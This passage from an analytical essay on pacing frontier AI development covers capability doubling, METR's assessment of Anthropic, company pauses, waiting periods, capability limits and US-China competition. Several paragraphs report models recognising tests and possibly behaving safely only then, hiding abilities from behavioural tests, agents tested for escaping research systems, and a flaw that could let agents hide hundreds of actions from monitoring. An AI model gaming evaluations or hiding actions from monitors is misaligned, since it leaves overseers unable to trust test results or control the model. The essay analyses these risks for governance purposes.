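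The doubling time is still useful for comparing delays because it indicates how different the newest systems may be by the time a government or company responds to an incident. A June model opened the Medicare files, and by the time Australian officials learned of it, the leading models could probably handle tasks more than 50% longer. Rules written in response to the June model might already have been out of date.

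### Signals that are getting weaker

METR warned in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would rise from 16 to 128 hours within a year, and the current tasks could not reliably track the increase. Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to prepare because METR has to time people on them before it can score a model. A skilled person working 40 hours a week needs more than three weeks to finish a single 128-hour task.

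Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several leading models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now old. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but if a model behaves well only when it recognises one, a clean result is less informative.

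Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models without ever flagging a safe one. A model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test half the time and then behave safely, the test catches only 45 per cent of them. Developers would see more models pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise to 12 per cent.

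A third problem is that outsiders mostly see models the companies have chosen to release. METR examined unreleased models and other internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that somebody looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from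 one jump.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of the acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

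If METR is roughly right and task length follows the same path, the doubling time is falling but the companies' delays are not. During an 84-day delay, capability goes through about 0.7 doublings if it doubles every four months and 1.4 if it doubles every two months.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same document, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate on that figure, but a reader would not have guessed how close the company was to a factor of 2.

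Readers of METR's assessment cannot check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what drove the acceleration would risk showing others how to go faster. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections. A trusted evaluator that publishes only a verdict is again one way around it.

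### What the pauses achieved

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments by AI companies to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before they have safeguards for it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed such a pledge from its policy. It would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has some justification, because a company that is barely ahead delays the frontier only briefly by stopping. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, none of them would have to stop in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. The commitments would therefore weaken as the race became closer.

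The pauses that took place were short and mainly improved security. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired before resuming. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

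On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and had paused the general release of new frontier models. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

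A six-week delay is about a third of a four-month doubling time. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the delay less weight because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the training begin. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a filing to investors on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the article accepts that something was postponed, but rivals still can't check when or by how much.

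AI companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. All these models were probably in preparation before Anthropic's delay, rather than a response to it. But they show that Anthropic's pause left its competitors free to advance, and that a company can postpone its next generation of models while still selling the present one.

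The pauses therefore did more to improve security than to control the pace of development. The security gains mattered because a thief who stole a paused model could continue developing it. OpenAI and Anthropic also showed that a leading company can interrupt its most important work without collapsing. But neither pause was part of a wider halt, and no company made its pause depend on evidence that another had stopped.

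### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and OpenAI followed.

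Evaluators could shorten several of the delays in the table. An outside evaluator on the premises might have asked in May why agents were communicating unexpectedly, and could have told the Australian government in June instead of September. Evaluators could also confirm the start and end of a pause on the day each happens, and help keep the delay in news of hidden progress below Fudenberg and Koh's critical value.

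How much outside evaluators can achieve depends on what they are allowed to see and disclose. In his response to Amodei's second essay, thezvi reports that the companies are doing useful things but have not provided the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace had the same difficulty, since the evaluators could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence but not the evidence itself. This might not matter for confirming a pause, because saying that training has stopped doesn't show rivals how to build a model, but it matters more when the public has to judge how dangerous a model is.

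An evaluator also needs someone to report to. If only the company that employs the researchers can act on the report, it may still be slow to decide, even if the warning comes sooner.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build better ones still. No model can yet produce its successor without people, but Amodei thinks one may be able to soon. He therefore proposes a compulsory interval between training a new frontier model and using it for research on more capable ones. He likens this interval to a control rod in a reactor, but it is closer to the delayed neutrons described earlier, because both are slow steps in the growth itself.

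He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has begun with an experimental wait of 14 days. Work on safety and security is exempt, so that people can begin to understand the new model before it speeds up the development of the next one.

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long that head start would need to be. OpenAI identified the July attackers nine days after they reached Hugging Face, within a 14-day window. But that was at least 50 days after the first odd communications in May, and the people concerned learned of the Medicare and Gemini incidents after about three and four months, respectively. If dangerous habits take as long to notice in future models, a 14-day wait will usually be too short, while 60 to 90 days would catch some of them. A wait also helps only if people test the model hard while it lasts, and a small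 trial may not reveal faults that appear when thousands of agents work together.

A waiting period after each new AI model would slow the race less than it might seem. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal using a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this simulation, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

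A 60-day wait before using each new AI model would delay progress by less than 60 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the previous model lets them work at 80 per cent of the speed they would reach with the new one, each wait loses 12 days of progress. The wait would have more effect if each model were much better at research than the last, which is also when it would be most needed. The exact figures depend on a forecast that nobody can check in advance, but access to old tools would reduce the effect of waiting in any race.

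Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the scale of Anthropic's commitment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the right response is to stop the car.

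### Limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests the limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of progress and agreement on what monitoring each threshold requires.

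A waiting period restricts the speed of development at any capability level, whereas a capability limit sets a maximum level and lets developers work at any speed below it. A capability limit is therefore closer to pacing as Fudenberg and Koh define it, with the limit serving as their safety threshold. It also avoids the weakness that Gould and Bostock identified, because researchers could not get past the limit by working with the previous model.

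Limits on AI development depend on how the models are measured. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

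Developers can measure perplexity throughout training instead of waiting to test the finished model, and the scale has no ceiling like that of METR's tasks. A model would also have less opportunity to hide its abilities than in a test of its behaviour. But perplexity is only an indirect measure of danger. Later training, better tools or more time to think can make a model much better at hacking without improving its general predictions of text. Companies would also need to use the same secret texts, since a model predicts a passage more easily if it has already seen it. Companies could get around a limit based on perplexity alone in several ways, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too.

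### Enforcement and the law

Most of these proposals have no institution to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI plan gave more detail on protecting companies from state laws than on the measurements, thresholds and independent assessors that would make it work. Amodei's second essay recommends five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing. According to UA.News, companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and a regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports in a way that a reluctant company couldn't game.

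Anthropic exempts safety work from the 14-day wait, but an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. For now, the company itself decides which work qualifies. If the wait were required by law, inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, much as inspectors of biological laboratories have to distinguish work on vaccines from work on weapons.

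The companies can't just agree on limits, because competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict their output together, whatever their motive. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A statute would avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, but passing one adds the slowest stage of all. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei wrote in June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Congress could take years to require a pause that companies could agree on in a week if the law let them.

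### China and the size of the lead

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In January he agreed that a mutual slowdown would be better for the world if anyone could enforce it. These positions are compatible because he still wants to slow down. However, if China stopped too, only his first reason for not stopping would disappear.

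His own figures limit what America can do alone. He puts its lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the lead is simply a stock of time that American companies can spend while China continues at the same pace:

| Slowdown | Time gained | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
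|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, in Gould and Bostock's model | 37 days | 20% | 10% |
| 60-day wait, in the same model | 126 days | 69% | 35% |
| One extra year | 365 days | 200% | 100% |
| Two extra years | 730 days | 400% | 200% |

The lead would be long enough for the legal wait but not for the year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that it is serious. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then slowly.

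A slowdown by America alone may work better than the table indicates. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they might slow down too if they had no new ones to learn from. Amodei also favours tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would extend America's lead while the slowdown reduced it. But it is uncertain whether Chinese companies would slow down, and export controls give China a reason to distrust America when asked to agree to a joint halt.

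### Who gains from speed and from rules

Critics of the proposals often focus on who is making them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, told readers of Amodei's essay that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let incumbents keep out competitors. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down. The worry about incumbents applies better to audits and paperwork than to the waiting period, which would restrain only companies at the frontier and might let start-ups catch up.

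Investment in the leading companies also makes stopping harder. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November, in the largest flotation in history. The company had warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The new shareholders have more to lose from a ban than they did before they invested. The shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought a six-week delay would be expensive, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Investors might be less willing to accept a delay of a year.

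AI companies are also growing dependent on their own models. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If the company had to withdraw a dangerous model, it would at the same time lose much of its capacity to repair the damage.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, argued in January 2026 that constant talk of catastrophe frightens people away from the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He has an interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips, but he could be right. A faster race would be safer if extra money improved safety faster than it improved capability, and OpenAI did use its own agents to find weaknesses that people had missed. However, OpenAI found them while training was suspended, and Anthropic postponed a model to make time for its security work.
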